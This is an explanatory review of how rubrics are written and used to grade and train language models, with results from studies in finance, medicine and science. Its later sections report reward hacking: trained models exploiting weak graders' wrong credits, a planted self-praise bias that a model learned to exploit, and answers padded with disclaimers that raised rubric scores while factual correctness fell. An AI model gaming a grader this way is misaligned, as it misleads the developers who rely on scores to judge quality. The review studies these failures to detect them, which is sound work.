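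Because the check starts from criticisms, it mainly tests whether the grader finds faults and reveals little about false alarms. A grader that failed every paper on every criterion would agree with every criticism. The perfect score on the first question is therefore less impressive, since the grader had not found that any paper met all the conditions for success.

The scientists had also helped write the criteria. High coverage shows that they could largely predict their own objections, but another expert in the field might have raised different ones. The results also depend on how closely a criterion had to match a criticism to count as addressing it. The researchers didn't measure the coverage of the unedited drafts. Comparing those drafts with the same 247 criticisms would show how much the scientists' edits had added, without taking more of their time.

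### Criteria with and without the decisive figure

In finance, a rubric that covers the right topic can still be useless if it doesn't include the answer. Suppose an analyst asks for a company's ratio of debt to earnings, and the correct figure is 4.6. One answer gives 4.6, and another gives 3.1 because it uses earnings from the wrong year. Both meet the criterion "States the ratio of debt to earnings", but only the first meets "States a ratio of 4.6, within 1%". With the vaguer criterion, the grader would have to calculate the ratio itself to catch the error. Lin's exam graders had the same difficulty when they no longer had the official answer.

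*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds the expected figures before anyone answers the question. Experts write general principles for good financial research. Models turn these into reusable criteria for 200 types of task, which experts then screen. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol writes a rubric and researches every expected figure, using only sources available by a set date. Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and redoes the calculations. A person intervenes only if the rubric fails the system's automatic checks, so experts mostly correct the reusable criteria and don't see most of the rubrics.

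The team tested the rubrics on 125 questions from three benchmarks that include expert rubrics. Eight models had answered each question, and the team scored their answers with both the rubrics being tested and the expert ones. The table also includes Qworld, a general method for writing criteria from a question. It used the same model but did not research the figures.

| | BigFinanceBench | FrontierFinance | Finance Agent Benchmark |
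|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with expert ranking (tau), FinAutoRubric | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement with expert ranking (tau), Qworld | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Average difference from expert score (points out of 100), FinAutoRubric | 19.0 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Average difference from expert score (points out of 100), Qworld | 26.1 | 25.5 | 42.5 |
| Expert criteria matched, ignoring figures, FinAutoRubric | 78% | 45% | 94% |
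| Expert criteria matched, ignoring figures, Qworld | 92% | 68% | 94% |
| Expert criteria matched, including figures, FinAutoRubric | 61% | 41% | 81% |
| Expert criteria matched, including figures, Qworld | 24% | 17% | 17% |

Qworld named at least as many of the experts' requirements as FinAutoRubric did on every benchmark, but it rarely gave the correct value and ranked the answers less accurately. Qworld would have looked like the better method if coverage had been measured without checking the values.

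In the same study, a method called EvalAgent matched only 22% of the expert criteria with their figures on FrontierFinance, yet its ranking of models agreed with the experts' slightly better than FinAutoRubric's did (0.54). FinAutoRubric clearly beat most of its rivals only on BigFinanceBench. On the other two benchmarks, its differences from the strongest rival were small enough to be chance. A rubric needs correct figures to catch a wrong figure in an answer, but it can rank models correctly without them. An average difference of about 20 points from the expert score is also too large for deciding whether a single answer is good enough to use.

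It is unclear how much the experts' guidance contributed. On BigFinanceBench, removing the bank of reusable criteria reduced the share of matches with figures from 61% to 56%, and removing the second model's reviews reduced it to 42%. Both tests kept the general principles, so neither shows what would happen without any expert guidance.

### Analysts choose between two rubrics

All these comparisons assume that the expert rubric is right. To avoid that assumption, Lee and colleagues had three in-house analysts choose, for each of 45 questions, whether they would rather grade with the expert rubric or the FinAutoRubric version, without knowing which was which. They chose FinAutoRubric 107 times and the expert rubric 21 times, with 7 ties.

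The preference was strongest on FrontierFinance (42 to 2), where FinAutoRubric had agreed least with the expert scores. The analysts objected that some of the expert rubrics there gave points for unrequested facts. Low agreement with an expert rubric can therefore result from flaws in the expert rubric.

The analysts were not independent of the organisation developing the system, and they could see a difference between the two kinds of rubric, because only FinAutoRubric used fractions of a point. The analysts also disagreed about what makes a good rubric. One wanted most of the points on the final result, since an answer that stops halfway is useless to a client. Another wanted credit for each step, so a grader could see where a calculation went wrong. Both approaches are reasonable, and a firm could choose between them in its guidance. FinAutoRubric also made some plain mistakes. For example,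 in a question mainly about how a share price reacted to a new chief executive, it gave half the points for the executive's name and start date.

Three of the 45 expert rubrics each contained a factual error. One said that two of Intel's divisions had lost revenue in 2024, when both had grown. Another, for the restaurant chain Shake Shack, treated changes in administrative costs as affecting a profit measure that excludes them. Two of the three analysts noticed all three errors, and both had used an AI assistant to check figures. The third analyst had not used one, mentioned none of the errors and preferred the faulty Shake Shack rubric because of how it distributed the points. Experts may not check the facts in a rubric that looks plausible.

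### Physicians edit 7,034 drafts

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HealthRubrics, the largest of the three projects. The dataset has 7,034 examples, each with a real user's medical question and two models' answers. Three physicians first chose the better answer, and all three agreed in 55% of cases. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria from both answers and the majority's choice. One physician marked errors, unclear wording and omissions, and another checked the changes. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. About 75% of the rubrics needed one round, 15% needed two and 9% needed three.

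The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on the project, or 5.4 minutes per example. If that covers all the steps, a physician spent about a minute on each choice of answer or rubric review. If it covers only the rubric reviews, each took about two minutes, which is still very little time to read a question, two answers and up to 20 criteria and then think of what is missing. Canvas's rubrics took much longer, at 17.7 minutes each, though that included other work, such as reading a patient's history.

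To reuse the physicians' work, the team grouped similar criteria and worked with physicians to condense them into 119 principles, organised by the urgency of the question, the kind of uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. Under one principle, if a case needs a physical examination or a test, the answer should say so and avoid a definite diagnosis. For a new question, GPT-5.1 finds the relevant principles and turns them into criteria. As with FinAutoRubric, no expert has to see the new rubric, so the method is easy to extend to thousands of questions.

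The team did not check the rubrics' coverage, but it trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, with each kind of rubric. The results give a rough idea of how useful the editing was.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Safety and ethics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts edited by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |
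| Criteria from the 119 principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

Physicians' edits to the draft rubrics raised the score by 4.1 points on the full HealthBench and by 1.7 on HealthBench Hard, where the unedited drafts had already produced a gain of 16.0 points. The model trained on edited rubrics scored 3.6 points lower on the safety test, although Lyu and colleagues write that physicians' edits make safety-critical behaviour more consistent. Each method has only one reported result, so differences this small may be due to chance. The principles did about as well as the edited rubrics, which suggests that much of what the physicians added was general enough to reuse.

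### Whether a draft anchors its editor

Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgments close to a starting point they have seen. An expert who edits a draft rubric may correct its criteria without considering what they would have included if they had written it themselves. None of the three projects tested this by having some experts edit drafts while others wrote rubrics from scratch for the same questions.

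In a more direct comparison from Google's RubricsTree project, the model's choice of criteria matched the experts' choice more often when the experts corrected its list than when they chose from scratch. Anchoring would explain this gap, but so would experts finding several lists acceptable and leaving a reasonable one unchanged. That would be harmless unless the list omitted something important.

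One edit in *Into the Unknown* looks like anchoring. In the project on atoms in metals, one draft criterion was whether published work in a narrow field supported the motivation for the new method. The scientist widened the range of fields that would count and kept the rest. After reading an actual paper, the scientist complained that it summarised earlier work without showing how that work led to the method. The edited criterion did not express that distinction clearly enough for the grader to apply it. The draft may have focused the scientist on which literature to cite, although people also often fail to anticipate a fault until they see it.

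The format of a draft can also constrain its editors. The prompt for HealthRubrics specified criteria in "positive, additive form", and the rewritten rubrics kept that format. A physician worried about dangerous advice would have had to rephrase the warning as something a good answer does.

There is also evidence against strong anchoring. The scientist who reversed the order of the plasma project rejected the draft's basic plan, and additions were the most common kind of rubric edit. The 94% coverage of major weaknesses suggests that the edited rubrics had few serious gaps. However, working on the criteria may have influenced what the scientists later looked for in the papers.

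Having people correct answers instead of criteria can reduce dependence on the draft. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, tried this with people who worked with an AI agent on research paper abstracts or data visualisations. A model drafted criteria for each task and updated them as the person edited the work, sent comments or changed the criteria directly. The agent's first attempts scored 98% on abstracts and 89% on visualisations under rubrics written by a model alone, but 82% and 66% under the updated rubrics.

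Part of that drop results from the method, because people created the new criteria by correcting those same first attempts. A fairer test would apply the updated criteria to new answers and have other people judge whether the faults were real. Still, the approach makes sense for specialist fields, since a physician may not think to require a warning about pregnancy until an answer leaves it out.

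A precaution that takes less work is to ask experts for their requirements before they see a draft, as Lee and colleagues did. Each expert can then compare the draft with their own list. A team could also check whether experts are reading carefully by deleting an important criterion from some drafts and counting how many experts restore it.

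## Training models on rubric scores

Developers can also use rubric scores to train models, as Lyu and colleagues did with a small model and physician-edited rubrics. The score is then a proxy reward, a number that stands in for the quality people want. An early test was *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, a US company that sells training data to AI developers. It used rubric scores in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give answers like the ones that scored well. Reinforcement learning of this kind works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. Such a check is in effect a rubric with one criterion, and the paper extended it to questions whose answers must meet several.

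### The training loop

The team started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored each one against that question's rubric. A training algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) then compared the scores within the group:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If four answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, then repeats the process with other questions, without ever giving the model the rubrics.

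Only differences within a group matter, so a group of equally scored answers has no effect. This is a common problem with pass-or-fail rewards. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often it happens. If each of G answers passes with probability p, the chance that they all pass or all fail is:

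pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model samples a group of eight answers to a hard question and each has a 10% chance of passing, all eight will fail 43% of the time. Training that compares pass/fail scores within a group learns nothing from those groups, because every answer gets the same score. A rubric can still provide a training signal by scoring some failing answers higher than others.

### Explicit and implicit scoring

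Gunjal and colleagues needed rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, far more than experts could write. They had o3-mini or GPT-4o write each rubric from the question and a reference answer, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria each. The reference answers take the place of the expert's input, although in the paper's method they can come from human experts or stronger models.

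The rubric-writing model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The team then tried two ways of turning the criteria into a score. In explicit aggregation, the grader checks each criterion and a formula adds up the weights. In implicit aggregation, the grader reads the answer alongside the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

An invented rubric with the paper's weights illustrates the difference. It is for a question about the most sensitive test for stones in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and bladder. Answer A wrongly names ultrasound, while answer B correctly names a CT scan but rambles.

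| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Essential:* Names a non-contrast CT scan as the most sensitive test | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| *Important:* Explains that CT detects stones of different sizes and types | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| *Optional:* Is concise | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| *Pitfall:* Avoids saying that the scan needs contrast dye | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

Under explicit aggregation, both answers score 1.8 ÷ 2.8 = 0.64, so training would not favour the correct one. An implicit grader would probably rate B higher because B answers the question. It could also mark an answer down for a fault that no criterion mentions. But its rating is again a holistic grade, so a developer cannot trace it to particular criteria.

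### Results in medicine and science

The team tested the medical models on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and the science models on GPQA Diamond.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.0818 | 30.3 |
| None (Qwen's own instruction-tuned version) | 0.2359 | 36.0 |
| Plain rating from 1 to 10 | 0.2489 | 34.1 |
| Rating by comparison with the reference answer | 0.3155 | 37.8 |
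| Same four general criteria for every question | 0.2472 | 34.9 |
| Explicit, o3-mini's rubrics | 0.2559 | 33.3 |
| Explicit, GPT-4o's rubrics | 0.2979 | 30.3 |
| Implicit, o3-mini's rubrics | 0.3107 | 38.6 |
| Implicit, GPT-4o's rubrics | 0.3194 | 36.6 |

In this comparison, access to a good reference answer mattered much more than the rubric format. The best rubric method scored 0.3194 on HealthBench, a headline improvement of 28% over the 0.2489 from a plain rating. A grader that only compared each answer with the reference answer reached 0.3155, which is 94% of the same gain. The remaining difference of 0.004 is too small to distinguish from chance.

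A later study, *ARES* (2026), found a similar pattern. Comparison with a reference answer produced its highest HealthBench score, while question-specific rubrics did best on average across its benchmarks (52.7, compared with 49.5 for holistic grading without a reference). Reference comparison may do better on HealthBench because the benchmark mostly rewards answers for including the right content.

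The science results are weaker evidence. The best rubric method beat the plain rating by 4.5 percentage points, but its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. One explicit method did no better than the untrained model. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, where an earlier version reported 13%.

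Implicit aggregation beat explicit aggregation with both sets of rubrics and on both tests. The team concludes that letting a grader balance the criteria for each question works better than using fixed weights. That seems plausible, because the grader could apparently work out which criteria were essential without being told. In a separate test, removing the importance labels from the implicit grader's rubrics made almost no difference (0.376 without them, 0.372 with).

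### What the reference answers add

The team trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on others to measure what experts contribute. HealthBench already has physicians' rubrics, so the team could compare them directly with generated ones. All the rubric methods in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 0.239 |
| Rating by comparison with the reference answer | 0.317 |
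| Generated rubrics, no reference answer | 0.320 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 0.348 |
| Generated rubrics, with reference answer | 0.359 |

Compared with the plain rating, a rubric alone added 0.081, a reference answer alone added 0.078, and the two together added 0.120. The gains overlap, presumably because both show the grader what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference comparison, but the gap is only 0.003.

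Rubrics generated by a model that could see a reference answer did about as well as physicians' rubrics. This doesn't make the expert unnecessary, because the expert's knowledge may enter through the answer instead of the rubric. Generating rubrics could still save time, since a physician who has already written a good answer may not need to write a rubric too.

RubricBench reported much less favourable results for model-written rubrics, but those rubrics were written without reference answers. The Scale team also trained a small model, which even a mediocre rubric can improve, so the team's results may not extend to the best models of 2026.

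The size of the model that wrote the rubrics had little effect. Without reference answers, training with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter model gave a score of 0.319, compared with 0.327 for a model ten times larger and 0.342 for GPT-4o. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics, giving it the reference answers raised the score from 0.324 to 0.359.

Removing the pitfalls did no harm either, as the score rose from 0.372 to 0.384. The team suggests that models are bad at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain. The published prompt may also be partly responsible, because it requires each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A pitfall that begins with "Does not mention" may only repeat a presence criterion in negative form.

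### Smaller graders

Rubrics might also let a developer use a cheaper grader. The team trained the same model with four different graders, with and without rubrics.

| Grader | With rubrics | Plain rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.279 | 0.253 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 0.262 | 0.254 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.267 | 0.220 |

The smallest grader gained the most from rubrics, but the one twice its size gained almost nothing. If rubrics made up for a lack of ability, the gain should shrink steadily as graders get larger, so part of this pattern is probably due to chance.

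In another test, graders rated physicians' answers and versions that o3 had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped graders of every size to prefer the originals, and helped small graders most. However, the rubrics were derived from reference answers that were probably the same physicians' answers, so they would naturally favour the originals over the worse versions.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in these findings. It calls expert insight "crucial" in its summary of the paper, and it offers datasets built by "hand-picked experts" on its product page, *Generative AI Data Engine*. The ablation with reference answers supports the claim about expertise, but some of the marketing has weaker evidence behind it. In a demonstration for business customers, Scale AI reports that a small model trained on 51 legal cases beat GPT-4.1 by 79.49% to 76.92% on a 41-case test. Those percentages correspond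 to 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, a difference of one case.

### Rubrics that a model proposes for itself

If a small model can write useful rubrics, it might be able to write them for its own training. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, tried this on HealthBench with three small models and no human answers or criteria. The model being trained writes eight answers to a question. An untrained copy of the model merges them into one answer, then writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the merged answer. GPT-4o checks the original eight answers against these criteria, and each answer's reward is the share of criteria it meets.

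For a question about mild high blood pressure, for example, the criteria might be that an answer acknowledges the user's symptoms, suggests lifestyle changes, recommends seeing a healthcare provider, avoids a definitive diagnosis and uses an empathetic tone. An answer that meets all but the diagnosis criterion scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8.

Merging can help because the eight answers have different strengths. One may include a warning that the others omit. The merged answers scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher on HealthBench than the untrained models' single answers, so they could serve as a target for training.

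| HealthBench score | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Self-proposed rubrics | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Physicians' rubrics | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Yes-or-no match with the merged answer | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

Self-proposed rubrics did at least as well as physicians' rubrics on two of the three models. Their lead on Gemma is surprising because the test also used physicians' rubrics, though for other conversations. The margins of error of about 0.01 account only for the choice of test questions, so the lead could come from chance variation between training runs.

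The last row is a weak baseline because its reward, a yes-or-no match, often gives all eight answers the same score and leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. A rating from 1 to 10 would have been a fairer comparison.

The method can bring out knowledge that a model already has but uses inconsistently. It is much worse at correcting misconceptions. If all eight answers recommend the same wrong dose, the merged answer will probably repeat the error, and a criterion may then reward it. GPT-4o might be able to detect the error, but its task is only to check whether the answer meets the criterion. Training also stops helping once the model's answers become so similar that merging them adds little.

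### Rubrics drawn from published papers

Published research is another source of expertise that needs no new work from experts. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Qwen3-30B to write research plans. A model extracted the research goal and 15 criteria for a good plan from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, and a second model kept the best 10 criteria for each paper.

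An untrained copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed all seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient. The team penalized plans longer than 750 words because it had found that training on rubric scores otherwise made plans much longer.

The team then recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans written before and after training. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals, with 45 minutes for each comparison.

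| Question to the experts | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better addresses the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The overall result is convincing. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model 31 times to 2. The average rating rose more modestly, from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. Nobody carried out the plans, so the figure for research outcomes is a prediction.

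The last two rows show a drawback of the training. The plans became more complicated, even though cost-efficiency was one of the seven guidelines. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, rated them as decreasingly efficient.

Experts considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan. This supports the criteria that the rubrics include, but it doesn't show whether important ones are missing, because the experts did not list omissions. Some criteria also describe the particular method the paper used. For a goal about improving the instructions that models read before using software tools, one criterion required a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. A good plan could use a different method and fail this criterion.

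The team also trained models on medical papers and on recent preprints from several sciences. The model trained on medical papers did better on the preprints than the one trained on preprints, which suggests that the training mostly taught general habits, such as being thorough and following instructions, rather than knowledge of a field. Three leading models were the only graders in the final test, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from machine learning, where the same models' majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a kappa of only 0.30.

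### When the target and the test look alike

A higher rubric score after training is least informative when the same rubrics and grader were used to compute the training reward. Bansal and colleagues call such a score "by itself uninformative" because training is bound to raise it. The model may have become more helpful or learned what this grader accepts.

New questions remove one of these problems, since the model cannot have learned the answers to particular criteria, but it can still rely on habits that work on most rubrics of the same kind. If rubrics usually reward an answer for advising the user to see a doctor, a model can learn to give that advice every time, even when the user only asks how to spell a drug's name.

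A test is stronger when its rubrics come from a different author than the rubrics used in training. If a model trains on generated criteria and then scores higher on physicians' criteria, it has learned something that physicians also asked for. But both kinds of rubric tend to reward answers for what they include, and a grader used for both may misread them in the same way. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, has this second limitation too, because it uses Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the grader both in training and in the test on physicians' criteria.

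| Study | Final test | Same grader as in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, medicine | Physicians' rubrics | Yes |
| Gunjal and colleagues, science | Multiple-choice answer key | No |
| Jayalath and colleagues | Physicians' rubrics | Yes |
| Goel and colleagues, machine learning | Experts' preferences | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | Search results, and graders without the rubric | No |

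Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 examples and explained their grades, and the team condensed the explanations into a rubric of four criteria. Training on search results alone left the share of questions with an answer in the top three results at 71.9%, the same as with no rewriting. Adding the rubric raised it to 74.0%. Two graders that had not been given the rubric also gave slightly higher marks to the answers written from those results (0.755 on average, up from 0.743).

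These gains are small, but the model could not have produced them just by learning what its training grader rewards. They are weaker evidence about finance, because the test used general-knowledge questions.

Grading each answer several times is a less resource-intensive precaution, but it detects only inconsistent grading. *RAR^2* (2026) uses repeated grading and drops from the reward any criteria that the grader applies inconsistently, which brought the reward closer to experts' assessments. This method would keep a criterion that the grader misreads the same way every time.

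The choice of grader also makes results hard to compare between studies. After training on its own rubrics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.38 on HealthBench when GPT-4o graded both the training and the test, and 0.54 when larger Llama models graded both. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against ranking methods by the scores in their papers.

Experts' preferences are the most relevant test for specialist work, partly because experts can object to things that no criterion covers. When Goel and colleagues had the experts apply the rubrics, the share of criteria met rose from 73.8% to 79.8% after training. That result alone would have looked like a clear improvement, with no sign of the loss of feasibility. But the preference comparisons took 225 hours of expert time, so the team ran them only once, after training had finished. During development,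 the team used Claude Sonnet 4's scores to decide when to stop training, because beyond a certain point the training grader's scores kept rising while Claude's did not.

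## When training raises the rubric score and lowers quality

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied two ways in which a model's rubric score can keep rising while its answers stop improving or get worse. In grader failure, the grader marks criteria as met when they aren't, which a better grader fixes. In rubric failure, the grader applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important and the answers get worse in that respect. A better grader doesn't fix this because the fault is in the rubric.

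The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with model-written rubrics. They trained once in each field with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers to 300 test questions with the same rubrics. The panel's scores did not affect the training.

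### The exploitation rate

To measure grader failure, the team looked only at criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit, compared with 25 training steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose GPT-4o-mini credits an answer with four criteria that it had not credited 25 steps earlier, worth 5, 3, 2 and 2 points. All three panel members reject the 5-point criterion, and two of the three reject one of the 2-point criteria. Only unanimous rejections count, so the rate is 5 ÷ 12, or 42%.

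| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader in medicine, models two and four times larger showed the same pattern, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

The rise in the rate of wrong credits is better evidence of exploitation than its level, because graders also make mistakes on models that weren't trained on their scores. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% of medical criteria, according to the panel's majority. The untrained model met only about 29% of the rubric weight, so roughly one credit in six was already wrong. The strong grader's 15–21% may therefore be its ordinary error rate. Some of the weak grader's rise could also have a cause other than exploitation, since wrong credits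 make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows.

The panel's scores show that later training reversed some of the real improvement. In medicine with the weak grader, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's scores rose almost to the end. HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader and physicians' rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. (The paper describes this as losing 25% of the gain, but the loss is 19% by its own figures.) With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. By both measures, even the model trained with the weak grader finished well above its starting point.

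The panel also consists of models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. Its members' macro F1 was between 79 and 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, as high as the panel, so there is little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree. GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower, with 76 in medicine and 75 in science. However, the answers in this test came from models that had not been trained against these graders. Training reinforces answers that benefit from a grader's mistakes, so a grader that scores slightly lower in a static test can be a much worse source of rewards.

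In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted grader errors to get firmer evidence that such errors cause the damage. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself, and tracked the ordinary score separately. Training without a bonus raised a small model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the self-praise bonus, the score fell to 36.1. The model exploited the planted bias in six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers. Real biases are probably smaller than this bonus, but a developer would not know which ones to look for.

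### Three ways to earn credit wrongly

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. One criterion in the medical rubrics requires an answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers in this table are invented.

| Type of error | Share of cases | An answer that wrongly earns credit |
|---|---|---|
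| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass." (It leaves out the dilution.) |
| Infers something the answer does not state | 34.6% | "A slightly low blood count is normal in pregnancy." (It gives no reason.) |
| Accepts a related idea as the same | 29.4% | "Blood counts fall because the baby uses up iron." (This is a different cause.) |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The instructions already told graders to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so clearer instructions may not help much. Splitting compound criteria might help, since about a third of the errors involved a single missing part. The shares are approximate because GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, wrote the explanations of the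 errors and a smaller model sorted them.

### Stopping without a panel

Three leading models are too expensive for many developers to run throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap. The model first answers with the rubric in its instructions. A program then calculates how probable the same model would be to write those words with and without the rubric:

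gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being prompted to. In all four runs, it correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. A developer could stop training when the gap peaks.

The untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it could read them. When it couldn't, it scored 0.25, and training never raised that score above 0.38. The model could already produce most of what the rubrics required, so training mainly had to teach it what to include. But measuring the gap this way assumes that answers written to the rubric are ideal, so it can't reveal a bad rubric.

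### Better graders still reward worse answers

To look for rubric failure, the team took the medical model trained with the strong grader and compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 questions. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

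| Rating without a rubric | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85. The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Training with the weak grader lowered the overall rating in medicine by about 2.3 points, more than twice as much as training with the strong one.

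Factual correctness may have fallen without the model's statements becoming less reliable, because the scale counts errors. An answer scores 7 with no errors, 5 with one or two, and 3 with three or four. If 5% of statements are false, an answer with 20 statements contains one error and scores 5, while an answer with 60 contains three and scores 3. As the model met more of the criteria that ask for content, its answers contained more false statements, but the share of statements that were false had almost no relationship with how many of those criteria it met. Three false statements are still worse for a patient than one, but shorter answers might fix much of the problem.

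The instructions for grading without a rubric also favoured the untrained model. Under them, a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but another reader might accept some padding for a more complete answer. Physicians could settle this by comparing the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

The reversal was milder on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but the model had not trained on those rubrics, and the graders who gave these ratings did not see them. The questions themselves are a more likely explanation, since the trained model's answers to them were much shorter, at about 3,400 characters.

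### Why errors are harder to list than facts

The team suggests that the rubrics caused the decline by mostly rewarding answers for containing things. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks:

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact or topic appears | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| A safety disclaimer appears | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
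| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| The content is correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something unwanted is absent | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The first three rows are what the team calls presence criteria, with 90.2% of the weight. The last two are absence criteria, with 8.6%. Classing style as presence is debatable, because "uses jargon-free language" is about leaving something out, but presence criteria would still dominate without it. The largest gain was in disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer without knowing more medicine.

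The imbalance is hard to avoid because a physician can list the five or six facts that a good answer needs, but not every way an answer can go wrong. Specific criteria catch only the errors the physician anticipated. For a question about a missed dose of warfarin, a physician may think to penalize advice to take a double dose, but not an invented interaction with a common food. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" covers both errors, but applying it requires the medical knowledge that the rubric was supposed to give the grader.

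A general criterion also penalises only the first error. Suppose it is worth 5 points, each required fact is worth 5, and the model has a 30% chance of getting an uncertain fact right. In an answer with no errors so far, a guess changes the expected score by:

0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 5 = −2 points

A rubric like this rewards guessing in answers that are already wrong. Once an answer contains an error, it has lost the 5 points for having none, and each further guess adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points on average.

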